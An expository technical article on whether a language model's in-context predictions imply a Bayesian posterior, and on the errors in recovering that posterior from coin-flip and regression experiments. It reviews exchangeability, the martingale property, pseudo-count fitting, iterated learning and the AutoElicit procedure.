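# Approximation error in recovering a language model's implied posterior from in-context examples

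## What it means for a language model to imply a posterior

A large language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Training sets the numerical weights that determine those probabilities, and the weights then stay fixed. The model can still perform a new task by using examples in its prompt, the text that a user supplies. This is called in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends after Marie Curie's name. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish".

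The examples in a prompt can also be numerical, such as a list of coin flips or of patients' measurements and diagnoses. A statistician with such a list would often assume a simple model with an unknown parameter and express what the list reveals about the parameter as a probability distribution. Researchers have asked whether some distribution over the parameter would also account for a language model's predictions. The predictions only need to match those that would follow from such a distribution, and the language model need not store one.

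### A coin with an unknown bias

The simplest case is a coin with an unknown bias θ, the probability that a flip gives a one rather than a zero. The bias is a latent parameter, meaning that only the flips are observed. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses 32 flips, with 5 ones and 27 zeros.

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the distribution over the bias θ before any flips. Aswadi and colleagues use the Beta(1,1) distribution, under which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally probable. A Beta(a,b) distribution has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). The likelihood is the probability of the observed flips for a given bias, which for 5 ones and 27 zeros in a stated order is θ^5 × (1−θ)^27. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product to integrate to 1, which gives the posterior, here Beta(6,28).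 Each 1 in the data adds 1 to the first parameter, and each 0 adds 1 to the second. The posterior mean is 6/34, or 0.176, and the standard deviation is 0.064.

The predictive distribution gives the probabilities of the next flip after the flips seen so far. It averages over the possible biases, with the posterior as the weights:

p(next flip | flips so far) = ∫ p(next flip | θ) × p(θ | flips so far) dθ

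When the next flip is a one, the first factor under the integral is θ, so the predictive probability of a one equals the posterior mean, 0.176. Using the observed frequency instead would give 5/32, or 0.156. The difference comes from the prior and shrinks as flips accumulate.

### From predictions back to a posterior

A statistician who knows the posterior uses this equation to compute a prediction, but a researcher studying a language model has to infer the posterior from predictions. Putting the 32 flips in a prompt and reading off the probability of a one gives only the left-hand side. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, call the parameters of in-context learning latent because the procedure returns only predictions. A single probability is not enough to infer the posterior, since every distribution with a mean of 0.176 gives the same prediction for the next flip,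 whether its standard deviation is 0.064 or zero.

The view that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference goes back to Xie and colleagues. They considered training documents that each have a hidden concept, such as a short biography's progression from name to nationality to occupation. The concept determines the behaviour of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a word at each step. To predict such documents well, a model must infer the concept from the words so far. They wrote the model's output for a prompt as an integral like the one above, with the concept in place of the bias. They proved that, as examples accumulate, the most probable output approaches the best possible one if the prompt's concept is distinct enough from the alternatives. The result holds even though a prompt that strings together unrelated examples looks unlike the training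 documents.

This account gives only limited support for the case of a coin or a regression. Xie and colleagues assumed that the language model fits its training distribution exactly, so the integral follows from an assumption rather than a measurement. Their latent variable is also whatever concept organised the training text, which may not be the parameter a researcher has in mind. An explanatory post from the Stanford AI Lab describes experiments on 12 models, up to the largest GPT-3, in which replacing the correct outputs in the prompt's examples with random ones lowered performance only slightly. On the post's interpretation, the examples mostly help to locate a concept from training. If so, they can shift predictions without serving as data about how outputs depend on inputs. The post also describes an invented task, with pairings such as sports with animals, where the correct pairing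 did matter, so whether examples serve as such data probably depends on the task.

Xie and colleagues found in their synthetic experiments that performance was sensitive to the order of the examples. Order is the central issue in whether an implied posterior exists.

### When an implied posterior exists

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if their order does not change their joint probability. The Bayesian coin has this property. Under the flat prior, the first flip is a one with probability 1/2, and after a one the next flip is a zero with probability 1/3, so the sequence one-zero has probability 1/6. The sequence zero-one also has probability 1/6. Every ordering of 5 ones and 27 zeros has the same probability, about 1 in 6.6 million. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) notes that independent draws from a fixed distribution are always exchangeable. Exchangeable observations can also be correlated,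 as these flips are, because observing a one makes later ones more likely.

For language models, the exchangeability condition applies to whole examples. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, use documents or question-and-answer pairs as their units because nobody expects the words inside a sentence to be exchangeable.

Bruno de Finetti proved that if an infinite sequence is exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if we drew a parameter from some distribution, then drew the observations independently given that parameter. For coin flips, the parameter is the long-run frequency of ones, and the distribution it is drawn from is the prior. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, add that this prior is unique. A language model with exchangeable predictions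 for coin flips therefore has one implied prior over the bias and, after any prompt to which it gives nonzero probability, one implied posterior. De Finetti's result applies to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only if its predictions are exchangeable. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) calls such a transformer "in-context exchangeable".

The theorem concerns infinite sequences, and *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines the finite and infinite cases separately. The distinction matters because the theorem's conclusion can fail for a finite sequence. Suppose someone draws two balls, without replacement, from an urn with one white ball and one black ball. White-black and black-white each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. But no prior over a bias can reproduce these draws, because independent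 draws with a common bias would match in colour at least half the time, and these two balls never match.

For data richer than coin flips, de Finetti's theorem yields a distribution over entire data distributions, not over the coefficients of a model the researcher has chosen. A posterior over the coefficients of a linear regression also requires assuming that the language model's predictions stay within the linear family.

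The design of a standard transformer does not ensure exchangeability because, as Ye and Namkoong point out, the network encodes the position of each item. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that reordering the same examples often changes the predictions. Suppose that a model gives the next flip a 0.18 probability of being a one when the 5 ones come early in the prompt, and 0.25 when they come late. The likelihood depends only on the counts, so any given prior over the bias leads to the same posterior for both prompts. No prior can therefore produce both probabilities, and the model has no implied posterior over the bias. A model of a coin whose bias drifts over time might account for both probabilities, but it would have a different latent parameter.

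It is also not enough for a model's predictions to stay the same when the prompt is reordered. Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that together are equivalent to exchangeability. The prediction must not depend on the order of past observations, and, at every point, the next two observations must have the same joint probability when they are swapped. For example, a predictor might give a probability of 0.5 to a one on the first flip, 0.9 after a one and 0.5 after a zero. Over two flips it meets the first condition, because a single past flip can't be reordered. But it gives one-zero a probability of 0.05 and zero-one a probability of 0.25, while any prior over a fixed bias would make the two equal.

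The martingale property is the weaker requirement that a model's predictions don't change on average when it conditions on data it has generated itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested several language models for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They define it as equality between the prediction for the next observation and the prediction for any later one, given the same data. After the 32 flips, the Bayesian coin's predictive probability of a one is 6/34. Generating a one raises this to 7/35 and generating a zero lowers it to 6/35. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 6/34. The predictor in the previous paragraph lacks the property because its prediction starts at 0.5 and averages 0.7 after one generated flip. Every exchangeable sequence has the martingale property, so a violation rules out exchangeability. A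 sequence with the property need not be exchangeable, although Fortini and Petrone show that a predictor with the property becomes exchangeable in the limit of a long sequence.

Aswadi and colleagues review even weaker conditions, which allow predictions to drift somewhat but require them to converge over a long generated sequence. The limit then defines a distribution over the parameter, even though the early predictions do not obey Bayes' rule exactly.

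Chlon and colleagues accept that order effects rule out an exact Bayesian predictor, but argue that the useful thing to measure is how much those effects reduce predictive accuracy. They gave prompts of 256 binary observations to two versions of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, and compared the models' predictions, after mixing in 1% of a uniform distribution, with Bayesian ones. The average excess loss per prediction was small: 0.020 bits for the version with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits for the version with 14 billion, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. However, a Bayesian prediction of the next binary observation depends only on the posterior mean, so these results are better evidence for nearly Bayesian prediction than for a well-defined posterior with a particular spread.

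### Three posteriors and the gaps between them

Much of the difficulty in this field comes from confusing three distributions over the same parameter. The implied posterior is the distribution, if one exists, that would account for the language model's predictions given the in-context examples. The recovered posterior is a researcher's estimate of the implied posterior. The reference posterior comes from applying Bayes' rule to a stated prior and likelihood.

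The coin experiment by Aswadi and colleagues involves all three posteriors. They trained a transformer on flips from coins whose biases came from the flat prior, gave it the 32 flips, and had it generate many continuations. The frequencies of ones in the completed sequences form the recovered posterior, and Beta(6,28) is the reference. The implied posterior is that of the trained network, which only approximates the ideal predictor for such coins. In this case the recovered posterior followed the reference closely.

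| Pair of posteriors | Name of the gap | Can a researcher compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered and implied | Approximation error | Usually not, because the implied posterior is not available for comparison |
| Implied and reference | Reference gap | Usually not, for the same reason |
| Recovered and reference | Measured gap | Yes |

The measured gap combines the recovery procedure's error with the language model's departure from the reference, so a large gap may come from either. A small gap is more reassuring. Aswadi and colleagues treat agreement with a known reference as certifying the recovered distribution, although errors of opposite sign could in principle cancel.

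The reference gap also depends on the choice of prior. Under a Beta(1,11) prior, which favours low biases, the same 32 flips lead to Beta(6,38), with a mean of 0.136. A language model with that implied posterior would show a gap from Beta(6,28) even if it had updated exactly as Bayes' rule requires. To examine updating on its own, Capstick and colleagues also recover a prior from prompts without examples. They apply Bayes' rule to it and compare the result with the posterior they recover from prompts with examples. This removes the arbitrary choice of prior but introduces error from two recoveries instead of one.

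Correct updating doesn't guarantee that the model's beliefs match the world. If the coin's actual bias is 0.30, about 96% of the Beta(6,28) distribution lies below the true value because the flips were unrepresentative.

Published work often uses "approximation error" for a different quantity, the fit error, which is the difference between the language model's predictions and those of a simple model fitted to them. An advantage of fit error is that researchers can observe it. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for predictions at a range of inputs and fitted a linear model to the answers. They call the mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions the approximation error. They attribute large values to nonlinear predictions, and in that case a posterior over linear coefficients describes little of the language model's behavior.

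A small fit error does not show that the fitted values match the implied posterior. Suppose a language model's implied posterior over a coin's bias is exactly Beta(6,28). A single bias of 0.176 reproduces the model's prediction for the next flip with zero fit error. A researcher who repeated the fit a hundred times and treated the fitted values as the recovered posterior would get a spike at 0.176 with no spread, whereas the implied posterior has a standard deviation of 0.064.

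## Choosing questions whose answers can identify the posterior

A prediction for the next flip fixes only the posterior mean, so a researcher has to ask other questions to recover the spread. Suppose a language model gives the next flip a 0.6 probability of being a one. Beta(6,4) and Beta(60,40) both have a mean of 0.6, so either posterior would account for the prediction. Beta(6,4) has a standard deviation of 0.148, which leaves a bias of 0.4 quite plausible, while Beta(60,40) has a standard deviation of 0.049 and puts only about 2% of its probability on biases below 0.5.

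Falck and colleagues note that sequences of several generated observations can identify the distribution over the bias, although one-step predictions cannot. One-step predictions have the same limitation when there are more than two outcomes. Aswadi and colleagues point out that, for balls of many colours, the prediction depends only on the posterior mean of the colour proportions.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared seven language models with a Bayesian reference as coin flips accumulated. They asked the models only about the next flip, so they had no full posterior to compare with the reference and reported errors only in the mean.

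### Asking about two observations

If the bias is θ, the next two flips are both ones with probability θ². Averaging over the posterior gives the mean of θ², and the variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Therefore:

variance of θ = p(next two flips are both ones) − p(next flip is a one)²

The probability of two ones is 0.382 under Beta(6,4) and 0.362 under Beta(60,40). Subtracting the squared mean, 0.6² = 0.360, gives variances of 0.022 and 0.002, whose square roots are the standard deviations above.

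A researcher can get the joint probability of two ones from a language model by recording the probability of a one, adding a one to the prompt, recording the probability of another, and multiplying the two probabilities. If m is the first probability and q is the second, the posterior variance is m × (q − m), so for a given m, the size of the update gives the same information as the joint probability. Adding a one moves a Beta(6,4) prediction from 0.6 to 7/11, or 0.636, but moves a Beta(60,40) prediction only from 0.6 to 61/101, or 0.604.

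| Quantity | Beta(6,4) | Beta(60,40) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next flip is a one | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Probability that the next two flips are both ones | 0.382 | 0.362 |
| Prediction after one added one | 0.636 | 0.604 |
| Prediction after ten added ones | 0.800 | 0.636 |

Two-flip probabilities determine the posterior's variance but not its shape. A posterior that puts half its probability on a bias of 0.452 and half on 0.748 has the same mean and variance as Beta(6,4), so the two posteriors give the same probabilities for one or two flips. They differ slightly for three flips, where the probability of three ones is 0.2545 under Beta(6,4) and 0.2553 under the two-point posterior. In general, the probability of k ones in a row equals the posterior mean of θ^k, and the full set of these values determines the posterior. Rollouts, in which the model generates a long sequence of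 further observations, draw on many such joint probabilities at once.

### How accurate the answers need to be

The variance is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so it is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the implied posterior is Beta(60,40) and the measured joint probability is 0.372, which is too high by 0.01. The calculated variance is 0.012 instead of 0.002, and the standard deviation is 0.111 instead of 0.049. A Beta distribution with that spread has parameters that sum to about 18, not 100. If the measured value is too low by 0.01, the calculated variance is negative, which is impossible. For Beta(6,4), the same errors are less damaging, but they still produce parameter sums of about 6.5 and 19 instead of 10.

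Errors of this size are realistic. Chlon and colleagues reordered the worked examples in prompts for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and recorded the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the correct answer. The standard deviation of this probability across orderings averaged 0.016 per question. In their Bayesian prediction task, the variance across orderings was 0.0051. If that is the variance of a predicted probability, the standard deviation is about 0.07, twice the update that one flip should produce under Beta(6,4). Keeping the prompt identical except for the added flip may cancel some of this variation, because both predictions then use the same ordering.

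A longer run of added flips gives a clearer signal. After ten added ones, the predictions are 0.800 and 0.636, a gap of 0.164 compared with 0.032 after one. But interpreting the predictions then requires stronger assumptions. The posterior must be close to a Beta distribution, and the model must keep treating the observations as flips of the same coin. A run of ten ones might instead lead it to continue an apparent pattern.

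### Regression: which input and which output

In a regression, the researcher also chooses the input for each question and whether to ask for the full distribution of the response or only its mean. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two coefficients and a single observation, in which both inputs and the response are 1. The observation indicates that the coefficients sum to about 1 but doesn't determine their individual values.

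They compute the posterior under two priors. A Gaussian prior gives a posterior with a single smooth peak at (0.5, 0.5). A spike-and-slab prior gives each coefficient a substantial probability of being zero or close to it, so it favours explanations in which one coefficient accounts for nearly all of the effect. The resulting posterior has a different shape but the same mean, (0.5, 0.5). The two posteriors therefore give the same mean prediction at any new input, so no number of questions about the mean could distinguish them.

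Asking for the full distribution of the response can distinguish the two priors if the input is well chosen. At the input (1, −1), the response depends on the difference between the coefficients, and its predictive distribution has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior. Asking again about the input (1, 1) would reveal much less, because the response there depends on the sum of the coefficients, which the observation has already determined under both priors.

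The width of the predictive distribution also helps identify the posterior. For a linear model with noise variance σ² and posterior covariance matrix Σ, the variance of the response at input x is σ² + xᵀΣx. With two coefficients and a known σ², the variances at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are enough to calculate Σ. If σ² is unknown, a wide predictive distribution can reflect either noise in the data or uncertainty about the coefficients.

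Chlon and colleagues tested whether a language model's predictions contain this extra width. They compared Qwen2.5-7B's next-digit probabilities with two references: the full Bayesian prediction, and a least-squares prediction that has almost the same mean but leaves out uncertainty about the coefficients. After four examples with one input variable, the model was closer to the Bayesian prediction in 95% of cases, by an average of 0.65 bits. After 16 examples, the figures fell to 86% and 0.15 bits because the two references become more alike as data accumulate. Questions asked after only a few examples are therefore the most revealing. However, the model was still 0.77 bits away from the Bayesian prediction after four examples and 0.47 bits away after 16. Its predictions do seem to widen when a posterior would be wide, but they are far from accurate enough to calculate Σ.

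Fitting a regression to mean predictions at many inputs cannot distinguish the Gaussian posterior from the spike-and-slab posterior, however well the regression fits.

### Fitting prior pseudo-counts to an updating curve

For coin flips, a common way to use many predictions is to add examples one at a time and fit a prior to the resulting curve. Under a Beta(a,b) prior, the prediction after k ones in n flips is:

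p(next flip is a one) = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior has the same effect as *a* ones and *b* zeros observed before the prompt, so statisticians call *a* and *b* pseudo-counts. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) represents them as the balls in an urn before the observations in the prompt add more.

The prediction with no examples gives the prior mean, a/(a+b). The sum a+b, or prior strength, has to be estimated from how quickly the predictions change as examples are added. For example, if a model predicts 0.7 with no examples and 0.5 after 3 ones in 10 flips, only a strength of 10 satisfies the formula, so the fitted prior is Beta(7,3) and the recovered posterior is Beta(10,10). With a longer series of predictions, a researcher would choose the a and b that minimise the overall difference between the formula's predictions and the model's.

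This procedure assumes Bayesian updating, because it uses Bayes' rule to convert the speed of the updates into a prior strength. Consider a predictor that starts from Beta(2,2) but counts each flip as only half a flip. Its prediction is (2 + k/2) / (4 + n/2), which equals (4 + k) / (8 + n), the prediction of a correct Bayesian with a Beta(4,4) prior. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the updating curve whether the predictor gave the evidence too little weight or had a strong prior. Fitting the pseudo-counts cannot establish that the model updates correctly from the fitted prior, because the fit already assumes that it does.

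The fit is a partial test because it can still fail. Two predictions will usually determine the two pseudo-counts exactly, but a curve of 100 predictions may not follow the formula. A stricter test fits a and b to part of the curve and checks them against the rest. Success would support the combination of a Beta prior and Bayesian updating, though the ambiguity just described would remain.

Failure is also ambiguous, because a model can update exactly as Bayes' rule requires from a prior that is not a Beta distribution. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) includes a prior that gives equal probability to biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The predicted probability of a 1 is then the average of 0.2 and 0.8, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After a single 1, this is 0.680, close to the 0.667 from a flat prior. After five 1s and five 0s, the prediction is 0.5 under both priors, but another 1 raises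 it to 0.680 under the two-point prior and only 0.538 under the flat prior. Pseudo-counts fitted to the start of the two-point curve would therefore badly mispredict the rest, even though the updating followed Bayes' rule exactly.

### Evidence from coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They used open models, most with 8 billion weights or fewer, and read the probabilities of heads and tails directly, rescaling them to sum to 1. With no examples in the prompt, every model favoured heads on average across 50 wordings of a sentence about a coin flip. Stating how often the coin landed heads had little effect on models without instruction tuning (additional training to follow requests), which mostly still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Giving examples worked better than stating the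 bias. Three flips in the prompt improved the predictions markedly, although even 100 flips did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

Gupta and colleagues studied the updates using a sequence of 100 flips in which the probability of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 and 0.25 for the rest. The ordinary Beta formula captured the general shape of the models' predictions but not their speed of adjustment, so they added a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each flip, the modified formula multiplies both counts by γ, then adds 1 to the count for the observed outcome. A γ of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and smaller values make older flips count for less. They fitted γ to each model but did not fit the prior pseudo-counts.

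With a constant discount γ, the total of the two counts levels off at 1/(1−γ). The last column below gives this limit for each fitted γ.

| Model | Fitted γ | Limit of the total count |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.309 | 1.4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.327 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.466 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.491 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.690 | 3.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.878 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 8.4 |
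| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.911 | 11.2 |

For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the latest flip alone accounts for about 69% of the prediction. The instruction-tuned model had a much lower γ than the base model in the Gemma and Llama pairs, but a higher one in the Mistral pair.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most deviations come from poor priors. For a coin with a fixed bias, the fitted discount factors are evidence against this. Ordinary updating from a flat prior reaches a total count of 102 after 100 flips, which gives the posterior a standard deviation of 0.049 at a mean of 0.5. With the discount fitted to Llama-3.1-8B, the total stays near 8.4 however many flips follow, and the standard deviation at the same mean is 0.16. Discounting also makes predictions depend on the order of the flips, so no posterior over a fixed bias can account for them.

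The coin's bias changed halfway through the experiment, and a Bayesian who allowed for that possibility would also give recent flips more weight. The experiment therefore does not show that the models would discount older flips in this way if the bias were constant. Fitting γ to sequences from an unchanging coin would help distinguish a general tendency to discount older flips from Bayesian inference that allows for a changing bias. Gupta and colleagues say they treat each prediction as a point estimate, so their results describe how the posterior's mean changes but not its spread.

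Samanta and colleagues did use unchanging coins, with biases of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and 100 flips each, and tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. A strong prior centred on 0.5 could explain the small movements. Pseudo-counts don't explain the overshooting as easily, because the Beta formula always puts the prediction between the prior mean and the observed frequency. A prior concentrated on extreme biases could produce it, as the two-point example suggests.

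The format of the prompt also affected the error. For the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, the average error in the mean was 0.264 when each flip came in a separate message, 0.153 with ten flips per message and 0.182 with all 100 together. An updating curve from that model would give different pseudo-counts for the same flips, depending on how the researcher divided them into messages.

### Iterated in-context learning

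Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to recover a prior without fitting a curve. They showed GPT-4 the results of 10 coin flips and asked how many heads it would expect in 100 more. They treated the predicted proportion as the coin's bias, simulated 10 new flips with that bias, and put the results in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each. If every answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, the answers eventually follow the model's prior, whatever the starting data. The answers formed a U-shaped distribution, with most of the probability near 0 and 1, similar to results from human participants.

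Like the pseudo-count fit, the method assumes that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. Zhu and Griffiths state this assumption and had some independent support for it from a different task, judging the strength of causes. In that task, the recovered prior helped predict a separate set of GPT-4's judgments, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.79 for two types of cause, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for a flat prior. They did not run this check for coins, where the prior has little effect on the answers.

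Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that the U shape can appear without any prior. Suppose a model repeats the observed frequency, answering 70 when it sees 7 heads in 10. The simulated flips then make the frequency drift at random until it reaches 0 or 10 heads, where it stays. Each round reduces θ(1−θ) by a tenth on average, so after 12 rounds it has fallen to 28% of its starting value. By then, many chains are at or near 0 or 10 heads. Cui and Yu call the resulting distribution a "false prior".

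Cui and Yu propose varying the starting data as a check. A chain that samples from a posterior should end in the same distribution from any reasonable start, whereas a chain that repeats frequencies ends at 1 more often when it starts with more heads. GPT-4o-mini behaved like a chain that repeats frequencies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B gave consistent distributions from every start, but none was U-shaped. The two Claude distributions centred on 0.5, and Llama's leaned towards low values. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its U-shaped result remains unexplained but has not been refuted.

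A recovered distribution can pass the check without being a prior. GPT-4o's chains ended near a bias of 1 from every start. Cui and Yu attribute this to the model's tendency to avoid predicting zero heads, which kept the chains from collecting near 0. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites 2019 work in which learners that do not follow Bayes' rule produced qualitatively similar dynamics under repeated learning. Stable convergence is therefore weak evidence that the model was updating as the method assumes.

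## Fitting a simple statistical model to the language model's predictions

A regression has a coefficient for every input variable, so two pseudo-counts cannot describe a prior over its coefficients. Capstick and colleagues developed a recovery procedure for this case as part of AutoElicit, a method for obtaining priors for medical and other prediction tasks where labelled data are scarce. The main method prompts a language model for the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient. The recovery procedure uses only the language model's predictions, fits a linear model to them, and treats the fitted coefficients as a draw from the language model's implied distribution. They designed it to check whether a language model makes predictions using the same priors it gives when asked, and whether examples change those predictions as Bayes' rule requires.

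### The AutoElicit procedure

Take heart disease, where the inputs are ten facts about a patient and the output is a diagnosis. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Write a task description that names the inputs and the output and tells the language model to predict with a linear model, or with a logistic model if the output is a yes-or-no label.
2. Have a language model rephrase the two parts of the description, the system message (which sets the model's role) and the user message (which sets the task), ten times each. Pairing every version of one with every version of the other gives 100 descriptions.
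3. Draw 25 inputs at random, with every variable uniformly distributed between −5 and 5.
4. Ask the language model for a prediction at each input. For a regression this is a number, and for a classification it is the probability of a positive label.
5. Fit a linear model to the 25 predictions by maximum likelihood and record its coefficients.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 five times for each of the 100 descriptions.

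Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients that make the data most probable. If deviations from the line are Gaussian with constant variance, it gives the same coefficients as least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared deviations. The data here are the language model's predictions, so the fitted line describes the language model rather than the patients.

The procedure yields 500 sets of coefficients from 12,500 predictions. When the prompts contain no examples, Capstick and colleagues treat these sets as samples from the language model's prior. To recover a posterior, they add 25 labelled examples from the dataset to the prompts and run the procedure again, repeating this for five samples of examples. To test how the language model updates on the examples, they smooth the 500 prior samples into a continuous distribution, apply Bayes' rule to it using the same 25 examples, and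 compare the result with the recovered posterior.

Whether 25 predictions are enough to determine the coefficients depends on the number of variables. A linear model for heart disease has 11 unknowns, counting the intercept. The Breast Cancer dataset has 30 variables, which gives 31 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would reproduce all 25 predictions exactly, and maximum likelihood cannot choose among them. Yet Capstick and colleagues report fit errors well above zero for this dataset. Their code may have used fewer variables, added a constraint or stopped the fit early, and any of these would have affected the recovered coefficients.

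### Why classification uses logits

A straight line is a poor model of a probability because it eventually goes below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression instead assumes a straight line for the logit of the probability p:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Capstick and colleagues convert each predicted probability to a logit and fit the linear model to the logits. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, a probability of 0.73 has a logit of about 1, and every number on the logit scale corresponds to a valid probability.

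Converting probabilities to logits magnifies small differences near 0 and 1. Raising a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the logit by 0.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70, and a probability of exactly 1 has an infinite logit. The wide range of inputs makes extreme probabilities common. A true logistic model with ten variables, each with a coefficient of 0.5, would give a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99 at nearly a third of the inputs. A language model that writes its probabilities to two decimal places could not express those predictions accurately.

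A second difficulty would arise even with unlimited precision. A Bayesian model's predictive probability is an average over the posterior, and this averaging makes the logit a nonlinear function of the input. Suppose there is one input variable, and its coefficient has a Gaussian posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The averaged probability is 0.721 at an input of 1 and 0.948 at an input of 5, which correspond to logits of 0.95 and 2.90. If the coefficient were known to be exactly 1, the logits would be 1 and 5. A straight line fitted to the logits of the averaged predictions would have a slope below the posterior mean and some fit error, even though the predictor is exactly Bayesian and the logistic model is correct. Some fit error in a classification task may therefore reflect uncertainty about the coefficients rather than a failure to use a logistic model.

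### What the spread of the fits measures

Treating the 500 fits as a recovered distribution depends on an assumption in the paper's appendix. Capstick and colleagues assume that a single set of coefficients, drawn from the implied distribution, generates all 25 predictions in a fit. If so, each fit recovers the set that was drawn, and many fits give a sample from the distribution. Capstick and colleagues do not work out what happens if the assumption fails, but the effect can be calculated directly for a model with one coefficient.

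Let the implied posterior for the coefficient θ have mean m and standard deviation s. Suppose that the response at input x is exactly θx, with no observation noise and no intercept. The least-squares estimate from predictions y₁ to y₂₅ at inputs x₁ to x₂₅ is:

estimate of θ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ²

If all 25 predictions share one draw of θ, then every yᵢ equals θxᵢ and the estimate equals θ. Over many fits, the estimates have mean m and standard deviation s, as intended.

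If each prediction uses its own draw θᵢ, the estimate becomes Σ xᵢ²θᵢ / Σ xᵢ², a weighted average of 25 independent draws. Averaging removes most of the variation. The variance of the estimate is s² × Σ xᵢ⁴ / (Σ xᵢ²)². For inputs spread uniformly between −5 and 5, the average of x² is 25/3 and the average of x⁴ is 125, so the variance is approximately:

s² × 125 / (25 × (25/3)²) = 1.8s² / 25 = 0.072s²

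The standard deviation is therefore about 0.27s. With equal weights it would be 0.20s, but large inputs get more weight, which reduces the effective number of draws.

If each prediction is the mean of the predictive distribution, every yᵢ equals mxᵢ. Every fit then returns m, and the spread vanishes.

| How the 25 predictions arise | Standard deviation of the fits | Average squared fit error |
|---|---|---|
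| All share one draw of the coefficient | s | 0 |
| Each uses its own draw | about 0.27s | about 7.7s² |
| Each is the predictive mean | 0 | 0 |

The fits have the correct mean in every row, so the procedure can locate the centre of a posterior even when it gets the spread wrong. However, the fit error in the last column is zero both when the recovered posterior has the right spread and when it has none, so zero fit error doesn't establish that the spread is correct.

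With separate draws, the spread also depends on how many inputs and variables the researcher uses. Using 100 inputs per fit instead of 25 would halve the spread to about 0.13s without changing the language model's uncertainty. Adding variables increases the spread, because each prediction then combines several independent deviations. With ten variables that have equal, independent uncertainty, the same approximation gives 0.66s, and the small number of inputs per coefficient raises the spread further.

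A researcher could test for separate draws by varying the number of inputs, since the spread would stay at s under a shared draw. The researcher could also ask about one input many times in separate calls. If each answer used its own draw, the answers at an input of 4 would have a standard deviation of 4s, whereas answers that were predictive means would be identical.

Observation noise also widens the distribution of the fits in the shared-draw case. If each prediction includes simulated noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of the fits is about s² + σ²/208, where 208 is the typical sum of the squared inputs. For σ = 1 and s = 0.05, the fits would have a standard deviation of 0.085 instead of 0.05. According to the appendix, the distribution of the fits approaches the implied one as the number of fits increases, but more fits do not remove this extra width, which would require more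 inputs per fit.

An error in the spread can also make correct updating look incorrect. Suppose a language model's implied prior for a coefficient has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the examples alone give an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean of 0.80. If the model's predictions use separate draws, the recovered prior has a standard deviation of 0.27, and applying Bayes' rule to that prior gives a posterior mean of 0.22. The posterior recovered from the model's predictions would still be centred on 0.80, so the model would seem to have overreacted to the examples even though it had updated correctly.

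### One response or separate calls

The way the researcher collects the 25 predictions partly determines which row of the table applies. Suppose the posterior for the coefficient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the inputs are 2 and 4. A Bayesian simulator writing both answers in one response might produce 2.6 for the first. With no noise, this implies a coefficient of 1.3, so the second answer must be 5.2. The two answers share one draw of the coefficient because the first stays in the text and acts as an observation when the simulator produces the second.

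In separate calls, the coefficient drawn in one call does not carry over to the next. The second call might use a coefficient of 0.8 and give 3.2, and a line through the origin fitted to 2.6 and 3.2 would have a slope of 0.90. Independent calls have only the prompt in common, so any coefficients they consistently share must be fixed by its wording. The 500 fits would then vary mainly with the descriptions, the inputs and the randomness of text generation, which Capstick and colleagues kept low with a temperature of 0.1.

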